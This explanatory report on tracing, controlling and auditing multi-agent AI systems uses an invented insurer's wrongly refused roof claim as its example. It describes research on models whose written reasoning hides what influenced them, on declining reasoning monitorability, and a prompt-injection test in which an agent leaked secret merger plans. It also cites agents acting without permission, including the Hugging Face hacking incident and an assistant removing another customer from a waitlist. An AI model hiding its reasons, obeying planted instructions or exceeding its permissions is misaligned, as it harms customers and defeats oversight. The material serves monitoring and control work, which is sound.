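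| Step | Agent | Record in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Form reader | Opens the scanned form |
| 2 | Form reader | Writes "date of loss: 3 March" |
| 3 | Policy checker | Opens the policy record, which starts on 4 March |
| 4 | Policy checker | Answers "not in force" |
| 5 | Fraud checker | Opens past claims and finds two |
| 6 | Fraud checker | Passes on a note about the two earlier claims |
| 7 | Payment agent | Decides to refuse. Reasoning text: "The policy was not in force on the date of loss" |
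| 8 | Payment agent | Sets the claim's status to "refused" |
| 9 | Letter writer | Sends the refusal |

Four people might ask why this happened, and each needs a different answer:

- The builder wants to fix the fault. A good answer names the step to change and gives evidence that changing it would have produced the right result.
- The claims manager has to decide who was responsible. The name of the faulty agent is not enough, because responsibility falls on people. The manager needs to know who owned the form reader, who approved it for handwritten forms, and whether anyone knew that it confused digits.
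- The auditor wants to know whether the run followed the insurer's rules, and needs evidence that does not depend on an agent's own account of itself.
- The customer wants to know what to dispute. "We read the date of the storm as 3 March" is a useful answer, because the customer can correct it. The EU right to an explanation probably doesn't cover a roof claim, but the insurer needs an answer anyway if the customer complains.

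### Reading the model's reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. The experts whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed saw traces as a "gold-mine" because the chain of thought in them reveals how an agent reached its decision. It does so only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions the factors that influenced the decision.

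Researchers often test faithfulness with planted hints:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask the question again and add a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that the user favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran this test with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such hints significantly more often than other models do.

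*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the Anthropic test on 12 models that anyone can download, in 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases also gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the insurer's platform stores only an agent's final message, it may lose most of these acknowledgements.

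Agents get much of their information from tools rather than from a user's message, and their written reasoning is a less reliable record of how that information affects their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions along with signs of what the user would like to hear, such as a political leaning. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in something a tool returned, such as the user's emails. Among answers that followed the user's preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. For every model, this share was lower when the preference came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

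They also calculated how often a model followed the preference silently:

silent following = share of answers that follow × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, silent following is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers. Silent following was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent following increased for preferences in the user's message. The questions were about matters of opinion, and another model judged the answers, so these rates can't be applied directly to insurance claims. But the fraud checker's note reaches the payment agent in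 much the same way as a tool result, and the note never appears in the payment agent's reasoning.

Reasoning text is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. If a model can't follow a hint without a long calculation, it has to write the calculation down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that this generally held across 11 models, although a further test found no correlation between how much a model needed its reasoning and how often it mentioned the hint. An agent will probably have to show its calculation when it works out a payment with several deductions, but not when it reads a date or reacts to a note about earlier claims.

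Even reasoning that affects an agent's action may not accurately show when the model decided. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving around a simple grid. Editing their reasoning text strongly changed which action they preferred. But their preferences settled well before the text ended, so the last part may have justified a choice the model had already made.

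The newest models may make this harder. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and said that the model can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two imperfect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. OpenAI's chief scientist told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that the company is committed to keeping the reasoning interpretable. Customers may not see the full reasoning anyway, because developers worry that competitors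 would use it to train their own models.

An agent's written reasoning can help detect misconduct even when it is not a faithful account of why the agent acted. OpenAI has said that monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught them in the Hugging Face hacking incident, which Davies and Bearman call arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. If an agent writes that it plans to get around a restriction, somebody should investigate, but the absence of such a plan from its reasoning is much weaker evidence that it has none.

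### Finding the step at which the run failed

Automatic fault-finding uses a model to identify which step caused a run to fail. The usual target is the decisive error, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the roof claim, the obvious candidate is step 2, where the form reader misread the date. The policy checker's answer at step 4 was false, but it followed from the misread date.

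The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by groups of agents, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The paper introducing it tested three ways for a model to find the error: reading the whole run at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error.

Deng and colleagues' own method, DeFA, works in four stages:

1. It links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used.
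2. It lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It follows the links to see where each suspected error came from and what later steps did with it.
4. A model compares the suspects and chooses the decisive error.

In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One step retrieved the correct table, a later step left out the film *Demon Slayer*, and the final step gave five instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong count to the step that left out the film, which matched the dataset's label.

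The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method was right, using the same underlying model, GLM-5.2:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Halving | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |

DeFA scored higher than the seven other methods in the comparison. Even so, a manager who relied on it would blame the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, and a builder would start debugging at the wrong step in nearly half.

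Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, where Deng and colleagues report 85.4% for the agent and 80.3% for the exact step on a selection of text runs. But the failures in this dataset are artificial. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. The labels are dependable because the cause is known, but an inserted error may be easier to recognise than a natural one.

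In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program to find errors that had been inserted into agent runs. The program looked at one step at a time and could not compare steps. Using only the reasoning text, it found the inserted error in all 311 runs of one agent system in Who&When Pro and in 95.2% of runs of another. In the first system, the reasoning text also stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs because of how the creators had inserted the errors. Small models trained on those runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error.

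On a different dataset that mixed both kinds of failure, a similar word-counting program found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which could read all the steps so far, found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The insurer should therefore expect results closer to 53% than 80% on its own failures. These results don't show that DeFA relied on such clues, since nobody had trained it on the labels, and the untrained models that Xu and Gao tested mostly ignored the clues.

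*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends that a fault-finder should at least beat a crude rule such as "always blame the last step". People may follow that rule without noticing, because a complaint usually starts with the last thing an agent did. In the roof claim, the last agent to act was the letter writer, which did nothing wrong. *CoLFA* (2026) analysed 1,032 runs by groups of agents. In 65.3% of the cases where the decisive error was a decision, an agent other than the one that produced the final output made that decision.

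Better traces make it easier to find which agent caused a fault. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% when fault-finders saw agents' inputs and context as well as their outputs. In the roof claim, a fault-finder that saw only the agents' messages could not compare "3 March" with the scanned form. It would probably blame the policy checker, the first agent to say that the policy was not in force.

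*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording an automatic diagnosis as a proposal and, if the result would assign responsibility within an organisation, requiring a named person to make the decision. It also warns that an agent is sometimes the wrong thing to blame. For example, the form reader may have been unsure of the date but had no field for telling the policy checker. The fix would then be to add a field, and the person responsible for adding it might be whoever designed the connection between the two agents.

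### Replaying the run with one thing changed

A replay tests a suspected cause directly. The insurer restores the run as it stood before a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the agents continue. The insurer has to repeat each version several times, including the unchanged one, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The replay must use copies of the tools, or it could send real letters and payments.

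Suppose the insurer replays the roof claim 20 times in each of four versions:

| Change | Claim paid |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Date corrected to 5 March | 12 of 20 |
| Fraud checker's note removed | 0 of 20 |
| Both changes | 20 of 20 |

The wrong date was enough to get the claim refused. With the date corrected, the note about earlier claims still led to eight refusals, although the insurer's rules do not allow a refusal on that ground alone. If the note had no effect, a difference as large as 12 against 20 would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. The builder would have missed the note's effect by fixing only the form reader.

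The result also shows a weakness in the idea of a single decisive error. Correcting the date makes the run succeed only some of the time, so the definition doesn't make clear whether the date was the decisive error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes it possible to attribute a failure to several steps, which suits this claim better.

Experiments with inserted faults suggest that a visible mistake in a trace is often not what caused the bad result. *VERSE* (2026) describes 3,868 replays of successful runs, each with one inserted fault. Only 1,382, about 36%, failed. With two inserted faults, 81.0% of runs failed. When a model tried to diagnose the single-fault failures, its first choice was the right kind of fault in 62.0% of cases, but it named the exact step in only 36.9%. A replay could have tested each of its guesses.

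Researchers can also withhold information to see whether an agent needed it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that agents may still take an action when the decisive evidence for it is missing. The insurer could hide the policy record from the payment agent and see whether the agent still refuses the claim. If it does, the record may not have been the reason for the original refusal, even though the trace shows that the agent had access to it.

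To replay a decision, the insurer needs the saved inputs, the old instructions and the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn. The original data may also have changed. The insurer can afford a replay of 80 runs for a disputed claim but not for every claim. A replay shows what would have changed the outcome, but not who should have prevented the error.

### Asking another model to summarise the trace

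Few people will read a trace of several hundred steps, so the insurer could ask a model to summarise it in ordinary language, which takes seconds. But the summary can be no more accurate or complete than the trace, and the model may treat an agent's stated reasons as facts. For the roof claim, it might report that "the damage occurred before the policy began", repeating both the false date and the omission at step 7.

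In the closest test, Gema and colleagues asked a model to read transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored to the user's preference. The model scored a tailored answer higher than another answer about 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Showing it the reasoning text as well as the answer raised this rate by at most two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and brought no detectable improvement when the preference came through a tool. A weaker model gained slightly more from the reasoning text but did worse overall.

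A summary is safer if it cites a step for each statement and labels the agent's stated reasons as such. A reader could then see that "3 March" comes from the form reader at step 2 and check it against the scan.

The four methods give different explanations of the same refusal:

| Method | Explanation | What is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The policy was not in force | Accepts the false date and omits the earlier claims |
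| Fault-finder without the scan | The policy checker made the error | The checker was right about the date it received |
| Replay | The wrong date, and then the fraud checker's note | Who should have prevented it |
| Summary | The damage occurred before the policy began | Presents the false date as a fact |

### Whether explanations help people find errors

An accurate explanation can still fail to help its reader. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

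In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to compare the cost of an annual aquarium pass with daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up, and only three participants noticed.

The second study tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a tidy account of the process can hide a mistake in one step.

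For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full trace. Participants found errors in about 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. They judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The new display mostly made people faster and more confident, though with so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

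Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats for reasoning text on 50 people recruited from university classes. They inserted one error into some of the texts. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct texts. With the format most people preferred, which states a plan and then carries it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct texts. The study is weak evidence about long traces, because each format got at most 50 judgements and the texts averaged about four steps, but it does show that asking staff which format they like is a poor way to choose one.

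These results fit several earlier studies, cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's output whether or not it was correct. For the roof claim, the insurer could show a reviewer the scanned date and ask the reviewer to read it before revealing the agent's explanation. A reviewer who first reads that the policy was not in force may also read the digit as a 3.

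### What the record still establishes

The insurer can establish much about the roof claim without trusting any reasoning text. The trace shows that the form reader wrote "3 March", that the policy began on 4 March, and that the payment agent changed the claim's status. Anyone can check the 3 March date against the scan. These records come from the software around the agents, so a complete trace remains evidence even if every reason the agents gave is false.

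Permissions can also rule out explanations. If the payment agent's account can't open past claims, the agent could have learned of them only from another agent. The insurer can then find the fraud checker's note in the record of messages between agents and replay the case without it. The replay is needed because the records show what information the agent had and what it did, but not which information affected its decision.

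The practitioners' term "gold-mine" therefore fairly describes the tool calls in a trace, but the reasoning text is better treated as leads. An investigator can start with the recorded facts, use the reasoning text and a fault-finder to suggest causes, and replay the run to test the important ones.

For the roof claim, this gives the builder two faults to fix. The manager can ask who approved the form reader for handwriting and who let the fraud checker's notes reach the payment agent. The auditor has evidence of a broken rule that no agent mentioned. The insurer can tell the customer that it misread the date, but it should not say the error was the only thing that counted against the claim.

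## Limiting and stopping agents while they run

The customer received the letter before the invented insurer had worked out why its agents refused the roof claim. To prevent wrong actions, the insurer has to check each action before it takes effect. It can do this with a policy service, a program outside the agents that allows or blocks each action.

### One action from request to effect

Suppose the insurer's letter-writing agent is about to email a summary of a burst pipe claim to an outside repair firm. The steps below follow the system Oswal and Cadeddu built, which only allows or refuses actions, but add the option of referring an action to a person.

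1. When the agent starts, the platform gives it a credential that expires within minutes. The platform issues it on the basis of facts it can observe, such as where the program is running, so the agent can't choose its own identity.
2. The model picks the email tool and writes the recipient, subject and text.
3. The agent's software sends the proposed email to the policy service and waits.
4. The service identifies the agent from its credential, ignoring any name in the message, and checks whether somebody has switched the agent off.
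5. The service looks up the type of action. If nobody has defined that type, the service refuses and records the attempt, so an administrator can decide whether to add it.
6. The service compares the details with the rules, such as whether the repair firm is on the approved list.
7. The service allows the email, refuses it or refers it to a person, and records the decision.
8. If the answer is yes, the email goes out. If not, the agent gets the reason and can try something else, such as leaving out an attachment.

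Step 6 matters because an agent with permission to use a tool can still use it harmfully. An agent with access to the payment system could make a correct payment or a ruinous one, and the two would differ only in amount and recipient. If a person approves the email at step 7, the approval should cover only the email that person saw, so changing the recipient requires a new decision.

The check protects the insurer only if the agent has to go through it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes enforced checks from voluntary ones, which an agent can skip. On a low-code platform, the vendor determines which kind is possible. If the vendor supplies only logs, the insurer can detect a forbidden email after it is sent but can't prevent it.

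### Why a written instruction is weaker

The insurer could instead add "never send medical details outside the company" to the agent's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such rules "Pretty Please" requests. They make a bad action less likely, but nothing stops the action if the model proposes it anyway.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares written instructions with FORGE, a checker that runs outside the agent. In one test, an agent had to summarise a document that contained planted instructions. With only a written warning against leaks, it sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked nothing in five trials under each of three sets of rules, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time. In a separate system for researching drug side effects, agents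 were required to get approval before reading the data. They did so in all 15 runs with FORGE and in none of the 15 without it. The tests were small and used older models, which may follow instructions less well than current ones.

Putting rules in a model's prompt can make it break them more often. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked two models to plan responses to 200 real security incidents at a financial firm. Some actions, such as restoring a computer, needed approval. Adding the rules to the prompt lowered one model's share of rule-breaking plans from 54% to 47% but raised the other's from 36% to 87%. A simple rule-checking program then removed 466 unapproved actions from the plans. Some of those computers may have needed restoring, though, so a company would usually want to refer such an action to someone who can approve it.

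Outside checks are weaker when a rule has no exact definition. A program can enforce a payment limit, but it can't easily tell whether a customer has clearly agreed to a cancellation. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gave that kind of judgement to a second model that reads the whole conversation. On airline customer-service tasks, this raised the share of tasks that agents completed in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points, and it caught more violations with fewer blocks than checks on individual tool inputs did. The insurer can therefore use fixed rules wherever it can state them exactly, and a model or a person for the rest.

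### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Some actions are harmful only because of what came before them. The insurer may be willing to let an agent read medical files or email a repair firm, but not do both in one run. A check applied to each action separately would allow both.

Kaptein and colleagues, whose paper has the subtitle "Policies on Paths", express a rule as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1

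Here A is the agent, including its registered owner and purpose. P is its path, the steps it has completed in this run, and s is the action it proposes next. Σ is a record that all agents share. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. For a ban on external email after reading medical data, π is 1 if s sends an email outside the company and P includes opening a medical file, and 0 otherwise.

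| Steps so far | Proposed action | π | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the policy | Email the repair firm | 0 | Allow |
| Read the policy, read the medical file | Email the repair firm | 1 | Refuse |
| Read the policy, read the medical file | Email a senior handler | 0 | Allow |

The email to the repair firm can be identical in the first two rows. Ordinary access control would treat both cases the same way because it ignores P and Σ.

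The shared record matters when agents work in a chain. If the fraud-checking agent reads the medical file and describes it to the letter-writing agent, the second agent's path contains no medical file, so the service has to note in Σ that medical data has entered this claim. Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much information should pass from one agent's path to another's.

They combine the results of several rules into one score:

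v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The service compares v with thresholds and lets the action pass, pauses it for a correction or an approval, or blocks it. The formula treats the rules as independent, so if each of 20 rules gives a probability of 5%, v is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the service might block an action that no single rule would. The paper has no experiments, and the probabilities are hard to obtain. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, is developing such a service, but its scores currently indicate severity, not measured probabilities. Most of the rules that companies need, however, have yes-or-no answers and don't require probabilities.

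Path rules can block a lot of legitimate work. The ban above would stop the insurer from writing to an injured customer about the customer's own claim, so it needs an exception for the claimant's address. Palumbo and colleagues tested agents on a standard set of office tasks, with and without attacks. Agents with a basic defence completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Two sets of FORGE rules each cut the attack success rate to below 1%, but agents completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks under the more flexible set and 33.2% under the stricter one.

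By contrast, enforcement raised the average success rate on airline customer service from 74.7% to 81.5%. The rules there followed the airline's own procedures, and refusals included what the agent needed to correct. Delay is a smaller concern, since the median check took less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once.

Incomplete records also make agents harder to check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that traces which files went into an email attachment and returns "unknown" if it can't tell. Blocking both violations and unknowns reduced the number of attacked runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed ordinary runs fell only from 104 of 120 to 100. With part of the record missing, completed ordinary runs fell to 92. Referring unknowns to a person therefore makes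 sense, as long as there are few of them.

### Whether runtime checks or records come first

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that governing agents is mainly a runtime problem, for three reasons. An agent may exist only for one task, so a registration step that depends on a person will be skipped or become a bottleneck. An agent's model chooses actions while the agent runs, so nobody can list them all beforehand. And anyone can create an agent, so the company has to discover its agents rather than assume it issued them all.

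From this they derive "five primitives": discovery, identity, governance (deciding whether an action may go ahead), attestation (a record that outsiders can verify) and supply chain (knowing what an agent is made of and whether that has changed). They are unusually open about the costs:

- Every action waits for a network call, a policy decision and a database write.
- Every agent needs a helper program beside it to obtain its credentials. This has been the largest obstacle to adoption.
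- If the policy service fails, every agent that depends on it stops. A service that works 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year.
- The first agent needs several times as much code as an unchecked one, though later agents can reuse most of it.

They have no outcome data, so they can't show whether the design prevents enough incidents to justify these costs. They also say checks inside the agent are enough if its actions are few and fixed, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody will ever need proof of what it did. Many of the insurer's document finders meet these conditions.

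The practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted a catalogue of agents before anything else. An inventory alone does not stop an agent, but it makes sense to start there because a policy service can't apply a rule about medical data until somebody has labelled the places that hold it, and it can't refer a decision to an agent's owner if nobody knows who the owner is.

Kaptein and colleagues' design makes an agent's design-time record a condition for running it. Before the agent's first step, the service refuses to run it if its registration lacks an owner, a purpose or a risk class, or if its definition has changed since registration. Because waiting for perfect records would leave the most dangerous agents unchecked for months, the insurer could start with short inventory entries for all 2,400 agents. It could then put the 120 high-tier agents behind a policy service, using rules in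 a form such as Mavračić's Policy Cards.

### IBM's CUGA policy system

Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe a policy system for CUGA, IBM's open-source agent. Policies can intervene at five points:

| Policy | What it does | Possible use at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent Guard | Refuses a request before the agent starts | "Delete all closed claims" |
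| Playbook | Adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt | How to check a policy |
| Tool Guide | Adds advice to a tool's description | "This search leaves out claims before 2020" |
| Tool Approval | Pauses until a person approves the use of a tool | Any payment |
| Output Formatter | Puts the answer into a set format | A standard refusal letter |

Only Intent Guard and Tool Approval are designed to stop an action. Intent Guard recognises requests by keywords and similar meanings, so it can miss a request that is worded unusually. Tool Approval looks for the tool in the code the agent is about to run, so it doesn't depend on how the request is worded.

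The researchers measured how many tasks agents completed with and without the policy system. One test had 27 customer-care tasks in health insurance and the other had 26 office tasks:

| Model | Customer care | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75% → 100% | 49.2% → 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% → 96% | 28.5% → 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% → 96% | 50.0% → 68.5% |

These gains are large, but the tests measured task success, not harm prevented. In a closer study of the office tasks, five policies, which the paper's appendix lists as four playbooks and one tool guide, raised GPT-OSS-120B's success from 46.2% to 78.2%. They corrected ordinary mistakes, such as giving a total when the user had asked for an average, and none of them blocked an action or required approval. The policies addressed failures on the same 26 tasks used to measure the gain, so the gain on new tasks would probably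 be smaller. Agents used about 1.5 to 3.3 times as much text with the policy system, which raises the cost of every run. The results are a good reason to give agents specific instructions at the right moment, but Shlomov and colleagues showed blocking and approval only in a demonstration.

### The approval load

Referring actions to people quickly becomes expensive. The insurer's agents make 120,000 runs a day. If the policy service refers one action in 2% of them, people have to make

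120,000 × 0.02 = 2,400 decisions a day

At three minutes each, that is 120 hours of work, or 15 people doing nothing else for eight hours.

People can decide much faster than that, but they make more mistakes. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny agents' requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four displays. The last column applies the median decision times to the insurer's 2,400 decisions:

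| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Hours for 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 11 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 16 |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 26 |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 22 |

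Showing people more evidence seems clearly worth the extra time. The advantage of linking the steps over listing them in a log is less certain and could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Unsafe requests were common in the study but would be rare at the insurer, so reviewers there could easily stop expecting them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest study of approval by habit. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, and the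 testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But Anthropic's usage data shows a similar pattern, with users approving 97% of individual requests. They rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that people do think about an approval when they can judge what they are approving.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the change. The reviewers' approval rate for code written by people did not rise over the same period.

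Some users give up reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

Sending more actions to people could therefore make the insurer less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for 25 decisions and then tires. When the system referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of actions. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it can't show what share of actions it is best to refer to real people.

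The insurer has several ways to reduce the load. The policy service can refuse clear violations, allow clearly harmless actions and refer only the uncertain ones to people. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and returns the reason to the agent, which can often find a safer way. Only about 7% of chats interrupt a person. Cutting referrals from 2% of runs to 0.5% would leave the insurer with 600 decisions a day, or 30 hours of work. People could also approve a whole batch of supplier payments with the unusual ones marked, which is closer to judging a plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the approval prompt should show whether anyone can undo the action.

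A daily limit on each reviewer's decisions would also help. At 50 a day, the insurer would need 48 reviewers for 2,400 decisions but only 12 for 600. The insurer also has to decide what happens when no reviewer responds. Refusing is the safe default for a payment, but a delayed injury claim should go to a senior handler.

### Stopping an agent

A stop can cover anything from one run to every agent that uses a tool:

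| What to stop | How | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Refuse its next action | One claim needs finishing by hand |
| One agent | Turn off its trigger and refuse all its actions | New work piles up |
| A chain of agents | Stop every run that received work from the faulty agent | Many claims wait |
| One tool | Refuse every agent's use of it | All payments wait, including correct ones |

Stopping only the faulty agent is often not enough. If the form reader has misread 30 dates, the policy checker and the payment agent may already be using the wrong dates. The insurer can use the trace identifiers to find the affected runs, including tasks still in a queue. If it can't find them quickly, blocking the payment tool is safer than guessing which agents to stop.

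In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the policy service checks the off-switch on every request, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action, and any action the service has already allowed will still finish. The switch doesn't block access that bypasses the service, so the insurer should also revoke the agent's credentials and any temporary passes it still holds. As with retirement, this is harder if the agent shares a key with others. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a narrower method that gives each session its own temporary pass and revokes it as soon as the session breaks a rule.

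An agent may stop halfway through a task. If the payment agent stops after sending the money but before marking the claim as paid, it may pay again when somebody restarts it from the beginning. The insurer can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so the payment system rejects a second attempt with the same one. Before restarting any agent, its owner should decide whether to complete, reverse or abandon each unfinished run.

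Undoing an agent's mistake usually takes a new action, such as asking for a wrong payment back, and the agent may not have the access to do it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discussed a news report of an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking a class for its user. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The insurer should therefore name a person with the access to repair each high-tier agent's mistakes.

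Delaying actions that nobody can undo also helps. If the payment agent makes 50 payments over an eight-hour day, about one goes out every ten minutes. If its payments are wrong and staff take four hours to notice, about 25 will have gone out. A switch that stops the agent in one second instead of five minutes would prevent at most one more payment. Holding each payment for four hours would let the insurer cancel nearly all 25, though customers would wait longer for their money.

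Automatic limits can shorten the time before anyone notices a problem. The policy service could pause the payment agent if it makes more than ten payments in an hour or sends two to the same account. Claude Code's automatic mode similarly goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Such limits will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly on a busy day, so somebody has to be available to restart it.

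The owner, the deputy and whoever is on call should all be able to stop an agent without asking permission, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a late one. A second person should confirm that the fault is gone before the agent restarts. People hesitate to use a switch they have never tried, so the insurer should rehearse stopping its high-tier agents.

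## Auditing the records and controls

The team that runs the hypothetical insurer's inventory can check its own agent cards and practice stopping agents, but it will tend to test the agents it knows best. An audit is more informative if somebody outside the team chooses what to test. That person needs read access to the platforms' live configurations, and one senior manager should know the plan in case a test looks like an attack.

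### Five tests, in order

1. Plant test agents. The auditor asks employees in several departments to build harmless agents that read a dummy file, have no access to customer data and expire after 60 days. The auditor notes when each one appears in the inventory.
2. Compare cards with live configurations. The auditor draws cards at random, exports each agent's current tools, accounts and permissions, and lists the differences.
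3. Ask the named owners. The auditor asks each one which agents they own and how to stop them, and only then mentions the agent on the list.
4. Reconstruct a past decision. The auditor picks a settled claim and gives its trace to somebody who built none of the agents. That person has to reconstruct the run from its trigger to its final effect. The claim should come from the claims system, because a sample of stored traces can't include a run whose trace is missing.
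5. Time a stop. Without warning, the auditor tells whoever is on call to stop a particular agent. The clock runs until the last action takes effect, including queued tasks and work the agent has already passed on. If a real stop could hurt customers, the drill should use a copy.

Each test gives a measure. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Planted agents in the inventory after 30 days ÷ agents planted | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% |
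| Card accuracy | Cards without a material error ÷ cards sampled | 88 ÷ 100 = 88% |
| Confirmed owners | Agents whose named owner confirms ÷ agents sampled | 45 ÷ 60 = 75% |
| Traceable runs | Runs reconstructed from trigger to final effect ÷ runs sampled | 41 ÷ 50 = 82% |
| Time to stop | Time of the last effect − time of the order | 7 minutes |

One reconstruction can reveal a fault but can't give a percentage, so the auditor repeats a shorter version on 50 runs.

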